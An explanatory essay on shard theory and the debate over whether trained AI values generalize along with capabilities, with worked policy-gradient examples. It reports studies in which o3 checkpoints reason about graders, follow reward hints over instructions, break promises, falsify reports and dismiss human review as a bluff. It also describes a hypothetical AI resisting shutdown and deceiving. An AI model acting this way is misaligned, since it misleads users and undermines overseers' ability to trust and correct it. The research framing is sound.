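# Shard theory and whether learned values and capabilities generalize together

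## What shard theory says and what is in dispute

Shard theory is a hypothesis about where values come from, in people and in artificial neural networks. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposed it in 2022. On their account, an agent that learns from rewards develops many separate influences on its decisions rather than one overall goal. Past rewards build these influences, particular circumstances activate them, and the agent's values consist entirely of them.

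The hypothesis matters for AI safety because the rewards that build a system's values also build its skills. If one process produces both, a system whose skills generalize to unfamiliar situations may keep its values there too. Other researchers expect that an AI's skills will at some point generalize far beyond its training while its good behaviour fails to.

### Policies, rewards and new situations

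A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In reinforcement learning, the network serves as a *policy*, which takes in the agent's situation s and gives the probability of each possible action a, often written π(a | s). *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual cycle, in which the agent observes the state of its environment, acts, and then observes the next state and a *reward*, which is a single number. *Training* repeats this cycle many times while an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

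The experiments in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) are a small working example. Brown and Young trained an agent that sees a picture of an 8-by-8 maze and can move up, down, left or right. It earns +1 for reaching one particular object, such as a red cross, and -0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it. An episode ends when the agent reaches the object or after 200 steps, and each new episode uses a new maze. After 3 million training steps, Brown and Young put the agent in mazes with two objects, often ones it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first.

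Those last mazes test *generalization*, meaning what a policy does in situations that its training did not include. An agent that has learned to reach red crosses might be pursuing crosses, red things, or any object at all, because each of these goals would have earned the same reward in training. The agents' choices were still largely predictable. Brown and Young gave every object a single score for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would favour in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape generally counted for more than colour. So a network can act competently in a new situation while consistently pursuing something its trainers did not choose.

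*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) distinguishes two ways a policy can fail outside training. In *capability misgeneralization* the policy acts incompetently, while in *goal misgeneralization* it acts competently but brings about the wrong outcome. The paper takes an example of goal misgeneralization from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Langosco and colleagues (2021) rewarded agents for opening boxes, each of which used up one key. In training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In testing there were more keys than boxes, and the agents still skilfully collected keys they could not use.

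*Capability* here means an agent's competence at bringing about whatever outcomes it pursues, and *alignment* means that it has the values its developers intended. The key collectors remained capable but were not aligned.

Shard theory holds that training agents with reward does not by itself make reward their goal. Turner argued this in a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target". Reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to change the network, and whether the changed network's goal is then reward or keys is a separate factual question. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, by contrast, says that the reward signal "defines the goal of the agent". Turner writes on his website, TurnTrout, that his own earlier theorems about power-seeking had tacitly treated reward as the agent's goal, and that he sometimes fantasizes about retracting one of the papers.

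### The theory and its three assumptions

Pope and Turner, with Charles Foster and Logan Smith, set out the theory in *Shard Theory*, a series of essays that began in July 2022. The main statement, published that September, starts from the human brain, on the grounds that people are the only available example of general intelligence acquiring values. It rests on three assumptions.

1. The cortex, the part of the brain that does most of our thinking and deciding, learns nearly everything from scratch. The genome lays out its architecture and supplies some reflexes, but it does not write in an understanding of language or a wish for ice cream.
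2. The brain learns by prediction. It constantly guesses what the senses will report next and corrects itself when it is wrong, and in this way it builds up a *world model*, a stock of concepts and expectations about its surroundings.
3. The brain also learns by reinforcement. Simple, genetically fixed circuits respond to such things as sugar on the tongue, and when they fire they strengthen whatever computations led up to that moment.

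A *reinforcement event* is an occasion when reward strengthens some of the computations that led to it, and *credit assignment* is the part of learning that determines which ones. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a notice from CHAI, Turner's research centre, gives an example. You see a friend smile, and your reward circuitry fires. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit or to tell a joke. After enough such events you have a *shard*, a set of computations that inclines you to seek your friend's company when your friend is nearby and is mostly inactive otherwise.

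Shard theory's assumptions are less extreme than they first appear. Interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope said that he was not arguing for a blank slate, and that his default guess for any behavioural trait is half genes and half environment. He claims that genes shape values mainly by setting up the reward circuits, which then act through a lifetime of experience. He also raised a case that is hard to explain by past reward alone. Experimenters sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. When the experimenters then injected a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, the rats went straight to the sprayer, although every reward they had ever had from it was bad. Pope's explanation is that the genome fixes a predictor for the taste of salt, which becomes linked to whatever goes with salt in the learned world model, and that a second inborn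 mechanism can then make that thing attractive. This seems a reasonable addition to the theory, but it means that past reward is not the only thing that can direct an animal's behaviour.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Pope, raised a harder case. Separated twins grow up alike in many ways, and Filan suspected that this includes how religious they are. It is not obvious how a reward circuit for sugar or smiles would make someone religious. Pope suggested that genes might set how rewarding a feeling of awe is, but granted that religiosity is one of the more difficult traits to explain. *Shard Theory: An Overview* (Udell, 2022), which is sympathetic to the theory, raises another puzzle. People get better with age at working out which of their past actions were mistakes, and a fixed, primitive system of credit assignment doesn't give a good explanation for this improvement.

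How much of this matters for AI is debatable, since an artificial network has no genome. The two learning processes do carry over, because large language models first learn to predict text and then undergo reinforcement learning. Pope finds the likeness to the brain striking. Turner's later summary leaves out the brain comparison. He writes that a trained network computes intermediate concepts, such as whether a sentence is about cars, and that separate influences on its decisions come to depend on those concepts. All the active influences jointly determine its behaviour.

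### What counts as a value

Shard theorists use the word "value" very broadly. A *value*, for them, is any contextual influence on decisions that learning has put in place. Honesty can be one. So can the pull of a donut on the counter when you had planned to skip breakfast. Nothing in the definition requires that the person endorse the pull, or that it be good, or that it fit with the person's other values. (Nor has it anything to do with the "value function" of reinforcement learning textbooks, which estimates future reward.)

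Shard theory defines values broadly, so when a shard theorist concludes that a system's values will persist, the conclusion covers a desire for donuts as much as it covers noble values. Pope does recognize a narrower sense of the word. People want to remain good in a way that they do not want to remain better at one programming language than another, and he thinks that social feedback and reflection distinguish the values we endorse. But these are only some of the values the theory explains.

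Shard theory is also less of a theory than its name suggests. Turner wrote in October 2024 that he still thought it "broadly correct", but wished he had called it a "frame" and stated its claims separately so that people could attack each one. He added that it fits chatbots less naturally than agents, because it is harder to say what a chatbot's shards would be. *Team Shard*, MATS's page for a research mentoring programme that Turner helps to lead, still lists formalizing the theory mathematically as future work. In the theory's first summer, Udell guessed that the attempt would probably fail, but thought it worth making because rival accounts of learned values had so little support.

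### The opposing claim

Once an AI's capabilities begin to generalize far beyond its training, they will generalize further than its alignment. The AI will then be very good at pursuing something its developers did not intend, in domains they never tested.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stated the claim in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. His colleague Nate Soares named the predicted moment the *sharp left turn* in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Their reason, very roughly, is that a system gets corrective feedback from the world when its beliefs are false or its plans are bad, but not when its goals are unintended.

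Pope argues instead that alignment generalizes much further than capabilities. Suppose someone wants to build molecular machines out of proteins. Everyone already knows that the finished machines should not take anyone apart, even though nobody knows what the first twenty proteins should be. Pope infers that we can already judge outcomes well beyond those we can produce.

Pope's example is a good observation about judgement, but it is doubtful that it answers the claim it is aimed at. Soares had written in advance that a language model's ability to answer moral questions correctly would not reassure him, because knowing the right answer is different from acting on it. Humans can understand that natural selection "designed" them to reproduce and still use contraception. Part of the dispute is therefore over what "alignment" means. Pope's example is strong if the word means knowing what people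 would approve of, but it leaves the matter open if the word means being moved by that knowledge. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, traces another part of the disagreement to whether people picture future AI systems working under close human supervision or largely on their own.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

"Do values generalize with capabilities?" sounds like one question, and people on both sides argue as though it were. There are at least three.

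- **Do skills and values form together?** That is, do the same training events shape both?
- **Do they generalize together?** In new situations where the skill still works, does the value still direct it?
- **Are the values the intended ones?**

A skill and a value can form together and generalize together even if the value is not the one the trainer intended. For example, a teacher may want her pupils to care about getting things right. She cannot observe whether they care, so she praises answers that come quickly and sound confident. After years of this praise, one boy becomes good at arguing and comes to love winning arguments. The same praise produced both. Twenty years later, in board meetings that raise questions he never faced at school, he still argues well, but to win rather than to get things right.

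Changing a detail of the example changes the problem. If the grown man argues as well as ever but no longer cares about winning, and speaks for whoever pays him, then his skill generalized and his value did not. If he learned his technique from a debating manual and his love of winning from his older brothers, then the skill and the value did not form together.

The key-collecting agents may have learned in training to value collecting keys. If so, that value generalized along with the skill, but it was the wrong value from the start. Langosco and colleagues instead describe such cases as ones where the capability generalizes and the goal does not, which seems to support the sharp left turn. Pope reads a similar experiment the first way, as an agent that kept doing what it had done in training. His reading seems right as far as it goes, but it offers little comfort, since the boxes stay shut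 either way. The two readings call for different remedies. Developers need a way to preserve a value that would otherwise fail to generalize as the system grows, but if the wrong value generalizes well, they need to notice early and train differently.

### What is at stake

Soares describes an imaginary company, OpenMind, whose staff train an AI in many games and simulated worlds, where it pursues the objectives they describe to it. They also train it to let certain characters switch it off, and they train it on moral dilemmas, which it answers well. They conclude that alignment was easy. Then the system's capabilities jump, and it starts to resist shutdown and to deceive people when deception is useful.

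If that can happen, good behaviour in training and testing is little evidence of how a later, more capable system will behave. Soares admits that this leaves his view in an awkward position, because everyone has already seen most of the warning evidence he expects, and people who doubt him now may go on doubting until it is too late. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing systems cross major capability thresholds without a sharp turn, among other things.

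If values generalize along with capabilities, developers are in a much better position, because they can learn about the next system by observing the current one, and even partial success is useful. Udell imagines an AI with some humane shards among many strange ones, where the humane shards keep some influence as the whole system grows smarter. That hope depends on the answer to all three questions being yes. An AI that carries the wrong values into every new domain would repeat the key collector's failure with greater means at its disposal.

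AI companies already train on the assumption that values can spread. Brown and Young note that developers now build their leading systems in several stages, some of them intended to shape the values the system acts on. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI warn in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* that a model that appears aligned in training may not be aligned in use. They also found that rewarding good conduct only in health conversations reduced deception and cheating on tasks unrelated to health. This is encouraging evidence that good conduct can carry over to new subjects, but the study compared two models trained with the same amount of computing, so it does not test what happens when capability jumps, the case that worries Soares.

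## How one reinforcement event changes both a skill and a value

In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, one short formula describes everything a reward does to the agent, so you can check by hand that a single reward changes both a skill and a value.

### The update rule

*Policy-gradient* methods are a family of training algorithms that adjust the policy directly. Suppose the agent is in situation s, takes action a and earns reward R. The basic algorithm then changes the network's parameters, written together as θ, by

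Δθ = α · R · ∇θ log π(a | s)

The last term is the gradient, a list with one entry for each parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the logarithm of the action's probability rises as that parameter increases. Moving the parameters along the gradient therefore makes the agent more likely to repeat the action in that situation. The logarithm compensates for common actions getting more updates than rare ones. Programmers choose a small positive learning rate α so that no single event changes the network too much.

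Reward multiplies the change to the network. A reward of 2 makes the change twice as large as a reward of 1, a reward of -1 reverses it, and a reward of 0 leaves the network as it was. Practical algorithms usually replace the reward with a measure of how much better the outcome was than expected, and some limit the size of the step, but this measure is still used as a multiplier.

Reward appears nowhere else in the formula. The training algorithm receives it after the agent has acted, so the policy can learn from reward without representing, predicting or valuing it. The policy can also represent reward, though. If a network already computes something like "this will score well", and that computation makes the successful action more likely, the update can strengthen it like any other.

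The effect of a reinforcement event also depends on what the network has already learned, because the same parameters are used in many situations. Turner gives the example of someone who already runs from wolves and then gets scared by a bear. That person can easily learn to run from large furry animals, because they already have most of the necessary concepts.

### A diamond and a bead

Imagine an agent that sees one object at a time and either approaches it or doesn't. It notices only whether the object is a diamond and whether it is shiny. Its probability of approaching is

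σ(a · diamond + b · shiny)

where "diamond" and "shiny" are each 1 if the object has that feature and 0 if it doesn't, and a and b are the agent's only parameters. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. Both parameters start at 0, so the agent approaches everything half the time. The learning rate is 1.

If the agent approached with probability p, this policy's gradient has an entry of 1 - p for each feature the object has and 0 for each feature it lacks.

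The agent approaches a shiny diamond and the trainer gives it a reward of 1. Since p was 0.5, both a and b rise to 0.5. The agent has become better at the task, and now approaches shiny diamonds with probability σ(1), or 0.73. It has also become more drawn to shiny beads, which it now approaches with probability 0.62, although no trainer rewarded it for approaching one.

Suppose it approaches a shiny bead, and the trainer gives it a reward of -1. The bead isn't a diamond, so a stays at 0.5, while b falls by 1 - 0.62 = 0.38, to about 0.12. The table shows the probability of approach at each stage, including after a second penalty for approaching the bead.

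| Object | At the start | After rewarding the shiny diamond | After penalizing the bead | After penalizing the bead again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny diamond | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Dull diamond | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Shiny bead | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

A single update thus improved the agent's performance and shifted what it pursues. But the update did not determine whether the agent was pursuing diamonds or shiny things, and more of the same training would not have settled this. A second reward for a shiny diamond would have raised the probability of approaching the shiny diamond to 0.82, and the probabilities for the dull diamond and the bead to 0.68 each. After a thousand such rewards, a and b would still be equal, so the agent would be excellent at collecting shiny diamonds but would still approach beads as readily as dull diamonds.

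The contrast between the diamond and the bead separated the two features. If the trainer had rewarded a dull diamond instead of penalizing the bead, a would have risen to 0.88, but the bead would have kept its pull of 0.62. The second penalty in the table overshoots and makes b negative, so the agent prefers dull diamonds to shiny ones, which was not intended. Rewarding the agent for a few more shiny diamonds would correct this, provided it encountered them.

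This is a clear case of a skill and a value forming together, but it gives no reason to expect that the value will be the right one. It is clear partly because the agent is so simple and has no skill apart from its inclination to approach things. A real agent would also have to walk to the diamond, and the computations for walking might work for reaching any object. The same reinforcement event could strengthen its walking and its liking for diamonds in different parts of the network, and later training could then change one without the other.

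### How a child comes to want juice

Pope and Turner illustrate the same process with a baby and a pouch of juice. The baby starts with some reflexes and an inborn circuit that responds to sugar. It flails about, gets hold of a pouch in front of it, and some juice ends up in its mouth. The circuit fires, and credit assignment strengthens the computations that led to the taste. After a few such events the baby has a *subshard*, one small component of a future juice shard. This subshard amounts to "if juice is in front of me, grab it", which is hardly more than another reflex.

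On another day the pouch is behind the baby. By now the baby has learned, just by predicting what it will see next, that things continue to exist when they are out of view, so its world model includes the pouch and its location. If the baby turns round and drinks the juice, the reward strengthens a computation that depends on the world model as well as on what the baby can see. Grabbing and turning round are different movements, but both now depend on the concept of juice.

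Later the child can imagine simple plans. It thinks of toddling to the kitchen, its world model predicts juice there, and the juice shard makes the child more likely to go, which Pope and Turner describe as the shard bidding for the plan. When the plan works, the reward strengthens both the habit of thinking of such plans and the tendency to favour the ones that end in juice. At each stage the child becomes better at getting juice, and the juice shard influences more of what the child does.

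Pope and Turner argue that the baby comes to want juice rather than reward because credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that were present, and those thoughts were about juice. The baby could see the pouch and reach for it, but had no concept of a reward circuit, and so no thoughts about the circuit to strengthen. By the time people learn that such circuits exist, they have spent years wanting juice, company and many other things. They judge the idea of directly stimulating the circuit by what they already want, and most are not tempted.

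Adults care about the taste of juice as well as having it in their stomachs. Turner concedes a similar point about pizza. He thinks most people, unless very hungry, would rather feel the pleasure of eating pizza without having any than eat pizza without the pleasure. Pleasure may not be the same as the brain's reward signal, and Turner says he doesn't know how the two are related. Still, the preference shows that some human values attach to experiences very close to the reward, so the juice example cannot fully explain human values.

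### Turner's argument about reward

Turner makes the general case in "Reward is not the optimization target". He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He claims that deep reinforcement learning will not, in general, produce agents that care primarily about their reward. He also claims that a reward function is a poor description of how good different outcomes are, and is better thought of as a schedule of reinforcement that "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". The values an agent learns this way need not match the reward function.

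Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that recognized the rubbish and moved the robot's arm. Eventually the robot understands that the button changes how it thinks and acts, and it considers pressing the button itself. Doing so would make it more inclined to press buttons in future, so it would put away less rubbish. If the robot cares about putting rubbish away, that is a reason not to press the button.

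No agent in the real world meets the conditions of the theorems that seem to prove the opposite. These theorems show that a reinforcement learning algorithm must converge on the policy that earns the most reward under certain conditions, including that the agent tries everything. An AI that tried every available action would soon destroy itself. Turner argues that if the conditions held for people, the existence of cocaine on the other side of the world would force you to travel there and take it.

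Turner argues that agents don't necessarily come to want reward just because training keeps whatever earns high reward. By the same reasoning, natural selection, which kept whatever spread genes, would have produced people whose main aim is spreading their genes, and it did not. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching red things when the goal is the only red object. The diamond-and-bead problem therefore applies here too, with reward as a third candidate for what the agent learns to value.

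Turner's argument is convincing against the view that agents pursue reward by definition. It is weaker as a prediction, because it depends on reward-focused thoughts being absent when training starts. Turner defends this assumption with the example of a robot tidying a blue room. We don't expect the robot to begin by thinking "if I put the rubbish away, the wall will be blue", so he asks why we should expect it to begin by thinking "if I put the rubbish away, I'll get reward". This seems right about a robot that starts out knowing nothing, but Turner noted in 2022 that he had not analysed networks first trained on human text. He also limited the argument to policy-gradient methods without an explicit model of the environment, and allowed that systems that search for high-scoring actions as they run might differ.

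### Chan's objection

Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher who was broadly sympathetic to shard theory, argued in December 2022 that sophisticated AIs will probably behave much as if they were pursuing reward. In a narrow training environment, many features, such as redness or shininess, correlate with reward by accident. Most of these correlations disappear when developers train the agent on more kinds of task, so an agent that pursues red things does badly when the goal is blue. A policy that directly pursues some representation of reward does well on all these tasks, so training should increasingly favour it.

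Adding one feature to the diamond calculation can show why this is worrying. The feature, "the grader will reward this", is present in every task and starts with a weight of 0 like the others. The agent is then rewarded once each for collecting a diamond, leaving a maze and writing a sonnet, in that order, and each of these also has its own feature. By the same arithmetic as before, the weights on diamonds, mazes and sonnets end at 0.50, 0.38 and 0.29. Every reward strengthens the weight on the grader's approval, which ends at 1.17. In a fourth task where the only familiar feature is that a grader will reward a certain action, the agent takes that action with probability 0.76.

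Turner raised this possibility in the original essay, writing that a broad curriculum might reinforce reward-based thinking across many tasks while reinforcing each task-specific habit only in its own context. But he thought reward would probably remain a secondary concern, because an agent would develop other values first and then protect them.

Another reply is that a model could learn a goal other than reward or an accidental correlate of it. "Do what the user asked for" also applies across sonnets and mazes, and it earns the same reward wherever the grader judges correctly. Broad training will therefore remove redness as a goal without necessarily removing honest helpfulness. But graders make mistakes. If a program passes its tests without doing what the user wanted, and the grader looks only at the tests, then, as with the bead, the two goals lead to different behaviour, and reward favours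 pleasing the grader over doing the task.

In a discussion with Chan, Steven Byrnes argued that programmers don't want their systems to exploit errors in the reward, so they will change the training method when they see it happening. Chan answered that the programmers must judge the system somehow, and whatever they use to judge it becomes a second measure that the system is selected to satisfy. This seems right, but Byrnes's point still matters. A person who picks the best of ten finished systems applies far weaker selection than millions of updates do, and may catch errors that the automatic grader misses.

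Turner and Chan agree about the formula but disagree about which computations will be present for it to strengthen. Chan likes a comparison by Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, in which treating reward as the agent's goal is like Newtonian mechanics and treating it as a chisel is like general relativity. The simpler theory is false but gives good predictions in most situations. Experiments can test whether treating reward as the goal gives good predictions for trained AI systems.

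### Models that reason about their graders

The best evidence so far concerns o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), a study for OpenAI, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya compared checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training) from a stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. They searched the reasoning that the model writes before it acts for what they call *metagaming*, which is reasoning about scoring and oversight that lies outside the task's scenario.

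Metagaming increased over the run, both in tests of hard engineering work and in tests of honest behaviour. The model also searched its surroundings for a supposed grader more often. Late in the run, it wrote in one test, "we only care about grade for this conversation". Metagaming rose even in a test where the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase.

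This seems to be evidence against Turner's prediction, but a model's statements about reward are ambiguous. A model may write "reward" as shorthand for doing well, or because it was trained on many documents in which AIs talk that way. It may also pursue a high score as a means to something else. Turner made these points himself in 2025.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a test in which the same checkpoints are instructed to output one kind of number, while a stray field in the prompt hints that the other kind will earn reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint over the direct instruction more often than the early one did. It followed the hint when the field was named "reward", and increasingly when it was named "score" or "grade", but not when it was named "cost" or "loss", so it was not simply obeying any odd detail in the prompt. It also followed hints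 encoded in an extremely obscure programming language, which it decoded without outside help. Even when warned that following the hint would be misaligned, or told that humans would review its reasoning, it still sometimes did so. In some cases it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff.

Readers of these results disagreed about the model's motive. One argued that only a model that wants reward now would do something so crude, because a model with hidden long-term plans would avoid revealing them. A researcher familiar with the model replied that nobody could tell, because the model had not yet been trained to appear well behaved and so had little reason to think that being caught would have bad consequences. The reply is fair, because the hint test shows what the model will sacrifice for apparent reward but can't show whether reward is what it ultimately wants.

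Another problem with such tests is that a capable model may suspect that any grader it reads about in a prompt is a trap. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided this by changing what the model believed before the test began. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos. They further trained one copy of the model on documents describing a grader that rewards completing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, and another copy on documents in which these preferences were swapped. They then gave both copies the same task and compared their behaviour.

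The comparison needs both parties. If you only taught a model that graders like a certain style of code, it might adopt that style because it inferred that users like it too. Setting the grader against the leadership forces a choice, and swapping their preferences cancels out any general liking for one of the options. If G is the grader, D is the other party and f is some behaviour, the measure is

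rate of f when G wants f and D does not - rate of f when D wants f and G does not

A model that ignored both parties would score 0, and a model that always followed the grader would score 100 percentage points.

In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool, and could then finish its work only by using it. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an early checkpoint were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 points to 78 during training meant to make the model more capable. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

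The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it had read any of the documents, so believing that the grader wanted completion changed its behaviour very little. Its behaviour did change when it believed that the grader wanted honesty. The model could therefore keep its word, which one could take as good news, but its honesty depended on what it thought would earn reward, even when the company's leadership was said to want the opposite.

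Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 kinds of test and four checkpoints, the model showed a growing tendency to side with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Its preferences changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader, which makes it less likely that the later checkpoints were just better at absorbing the documents. The trend was strong in short programming tasks and in the promise task but mixed in two of the others, and the researchers don't know why.

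These findings support Chan's view more than the expectation many people took from Turner's title, but they do not directly test Chan's argument. Chan predicted that *broader* training would favour the pursuit of reward, whereas these experiments followed one model through *more* training. Separating the two effects would require training several models for the same length of time on narrower and wider ranges of tasks, and measuring how strongly each follows its grader.

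The findings also fit Turner's account of the mechanism well. The baby in the juice story has no concept of reward, but before its first reward a language model has already been trained on text about reinforcement learning, graders and AIs that cheat, so the update can strengthen thoughts about reward. Turner accepted this in 2025. He withdrew his argument that reward-focused thinking would come too late to matter, and said he considered reward optimization more likely than he had in 2022.

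He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a full reward optimizer by itself. To pass his test for one, a system must, more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks, choose a higher reward signal over completing the task. It must also try to influence the signal itself, for example by tampering with the program that computes it. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which the model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He also distinguishes such tampering from finding an unintended solution that scores well, which is most of what people call reward hacking.

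The o3 results don't meet Turner's standard, because the model was trying to satisfy its grader, not seize control of it. But developers should still be concerned, because a model can fail users without trying to control its grader. In one example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same experiments, a user asks for a random odd number and the model returns 4 because of a stray note about a grader that rewards even numbers.

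Some evidence suggests that pursuing the grader's approval can become part of a model's skill. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Fable 5 represents graders internally, even when it writes nothing about them, and that this unwritten reasoning increased during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the representation, the model's behaviour changed and it received less reward in training, so it had been using the representation to perform well. If such a value forms along with the skill, removing the value may also weaken the skill, at least as measured in the training environment.

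Later training can reduce the visible behaviour. The released version of o3 followed the hints in the number test less often than the late checkpoint did. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also ran the test with falsified reports. In that test, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples at the late checkpoint to 2.7% at release, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The two researchers could not tell whether the model had begun to behave well for better reasons or had only stopped writing its reasons down. In a test with an impossible programming task, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

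Broader training may not be able to determine which value an agent learns. In the diamond example, the trainer could discourage the love of shiny things by penalizing the agent when it approaches a bead. An agent that pursues its grader's approval offers no such opportunity, because it acts as its developers intended whenever the grader judges correctly. It earns the same reward as an honest agent in those cases and more when the grader is mistaken. Developers can correct some mistakes by improving the grader, but the agent will then learn what the improved grader approves of.

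## From forming together to generalizing together: the argument step by step

The boy whose teacher praised quick, confident answers might grow up to keep his skill at arguing and lose his love of winning, although the same praise produced both.

Shard theorists expect a closer tie than this in trained agents. They think a skill and a value built by the same rewards will also rely on the same concepts, so whatever extends one to new situations will also extend the other.

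### The argument

The version below is reconstructed from several texts, mainly the *Shard Theory* essays, Pope's AXRP interview, and his 2023 essays *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* and *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

1. When reward follows an action, training strengthens the computations that produced the action.
2. Those computations contain both know-how and a direction: how to reach something, and what to reach.
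3. The know-how and the direction refer to the same concepts in the agent's world model.
4. So when better concepts extend the know-how to new situations, they extend the direction to those situations too.

The example of the child who wants juice shows why this idea is appealing. When she finds out that shops sell juice, she learns how to get it in a strange town, and shops also become attractive to her. Nobody has to teach her separately to want the juice that shops sell.

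### Three conclusions

People draw three conclusions of very different strength from this argument. The weakest is that some value that training produced will direct the agent's new skills. The middle one is that roughly the same value that directed its skills in training will direct the new ones. The strongest is that the value its developers intended will direct them.

The weak conclusion needs only premises 1 and 2. If an agent acts skilfully in a new situation, something it learned is steering the skill. Hardly anyone disputes this, and it is compatible with the sharp left turn, because the AI that Soares describes would still be pursuing something it got from its training.

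The middle conclusion depends on all four premises and on an unlisted assumption that the new situation activates the value. Most of the disagreement is about that assumption.

The strong conclusion requires everything the middle one does, and also that the value formed in training was the one the developers intended. None of the four premises is about the developers' intentions, so proving all four wouldn't help establish this extra requirement. Pope accepts this. He said on AXRP that shard theory can't rule out evil values, because a theory that did would be wrong about humans, some of whom are evil.

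Pope's response to an old proposal shows how someone can reject the strong conclusion and keep the middle one. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested building machines that learn to recognize happiness in human faces and voices, and then rewarding more intelligent machines when people are happy. Yudkowsky replied that such a machine would fill the universe with molecular smiley faces. Pope doubts that Hibbard's plan would work, but he doesn't accept Yudkowsky's prediction either. He thinks the machine's values would depend on which rewards it actually received, what it was thinking before each one, and which of its other thoughts were similar to those earlier thoughts.

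Pope hopes to get from the middle conclusion to something near the strong one by experiment. If behaviour in training predicts behaviour elsewhere with enough regularity, developers can try a training method, see what it produces in unfamiliar situations, and adjust. He says they don't need to match human values exactly, only closely enough that AIs "don't literally kill us all". This plan is reasonable if the regularity holds at every level of capability and the mistakes along the way are survivable, but Soares expects the regularity to break down at the point where mistakes stop being survivable.

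Pope's advice for getting the right value in the first place is also "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions." He admits that this isn't easy, since developers often use learned reward functions without knowing exactly what these reward. When a reader asked whether he was just proposing to use the true reward function, Pope answered that he wasn't proposing anything, only arguing that one of Yudkowsky's examples didn't illustrate a failure of reinforcement learning.

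### Testing the premises

The claim that training strengthens whatever produced the rewarded action nearly restates the update rule. Pope extends it to new situations, writing that the first-order effect of training a model to do X in circumstance Y is to make actions similar to X more likely in circumstances similar to Y. That seems right, but what it predicts depends heavily on what counts as similar. In the earlier example, the agent, unlike its trainer, treated a shiny bead as similar to a shiny diamond. Pope adds that longer-term effects may be harder to predict, for instance when developers train each model on text that earlier models wrote.

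Premise 2, that the strengthened computations contain both know-how and a direction, is true of the agent as a whole but may be false of its parts. An agent with a general planner that accepts any goal could keep most of its know-how when its goal changes.

Pope himself supplies the best evidence against premise 3, that know-how and direction use the same concepts. On AXRP, he described taking a language model trained to predict text and training it further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Inspection shows that the model already represents the real logical relation, but after the further training its judgements quite often depend on something cruder, such as whether the two sentences share many words. It then scores perfectly on the training examples but fails on new ones. For example, it can wrongly judge that "The cat chased the dog" follows from "The dog chased the cat"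 because the words are the same.

So the right concept was in the network, but the decisions depended on a different one. The model's grasp of logic could keep improving without improving these judgements. This model is a classifier, not an agent with values, but an agent's values have to connect to its concepts in the same way. That connection can also go wrong, so an agent could understand honesty perfectly and still choose what to say based on whether it sounds honest.

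The same research also shows that the training examples predict which concept the model will use. If word overlap gives the wrong answer often enough in training, the model has to rely on something else. Developers can therefore address the problem if they have thought of the cruder concept they need to rule out.

Premise 4 is that better concepts extend the direction along with the know-how. A critic tested this with the case of a chatbot that developers train not to offend people, and later train on protein data so that it can design proteins. The critic asked whether the earlier training would stop it from accidentally killing patients.

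Pope replied that developers could train the new behaviour directly, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from a second model's predictions of what people would prefer. He also considered the case where developers had trained only the model's language. If the model plans in words before it writes out a protein, and the words accurately describe the protein, then training that constrains the words also constrains the protein. If the words and the proteins don't match, the training won't carry over to the proteins, but the model can't use its verbal planning to design better proteins either.

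This is a very good argument, probably the best one for premise 4, because the link that would make the model more capable also carries the value over to the new skill. However, Pope granted that a model might not work this way. If it designs proteins without using language, training its language may have little effect on what it designs. Premise 4 therefore holds when the model learns a new skill through the concepts that the value depends on, and it can fail when the model learns the skill another way.

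### A hundred tasks

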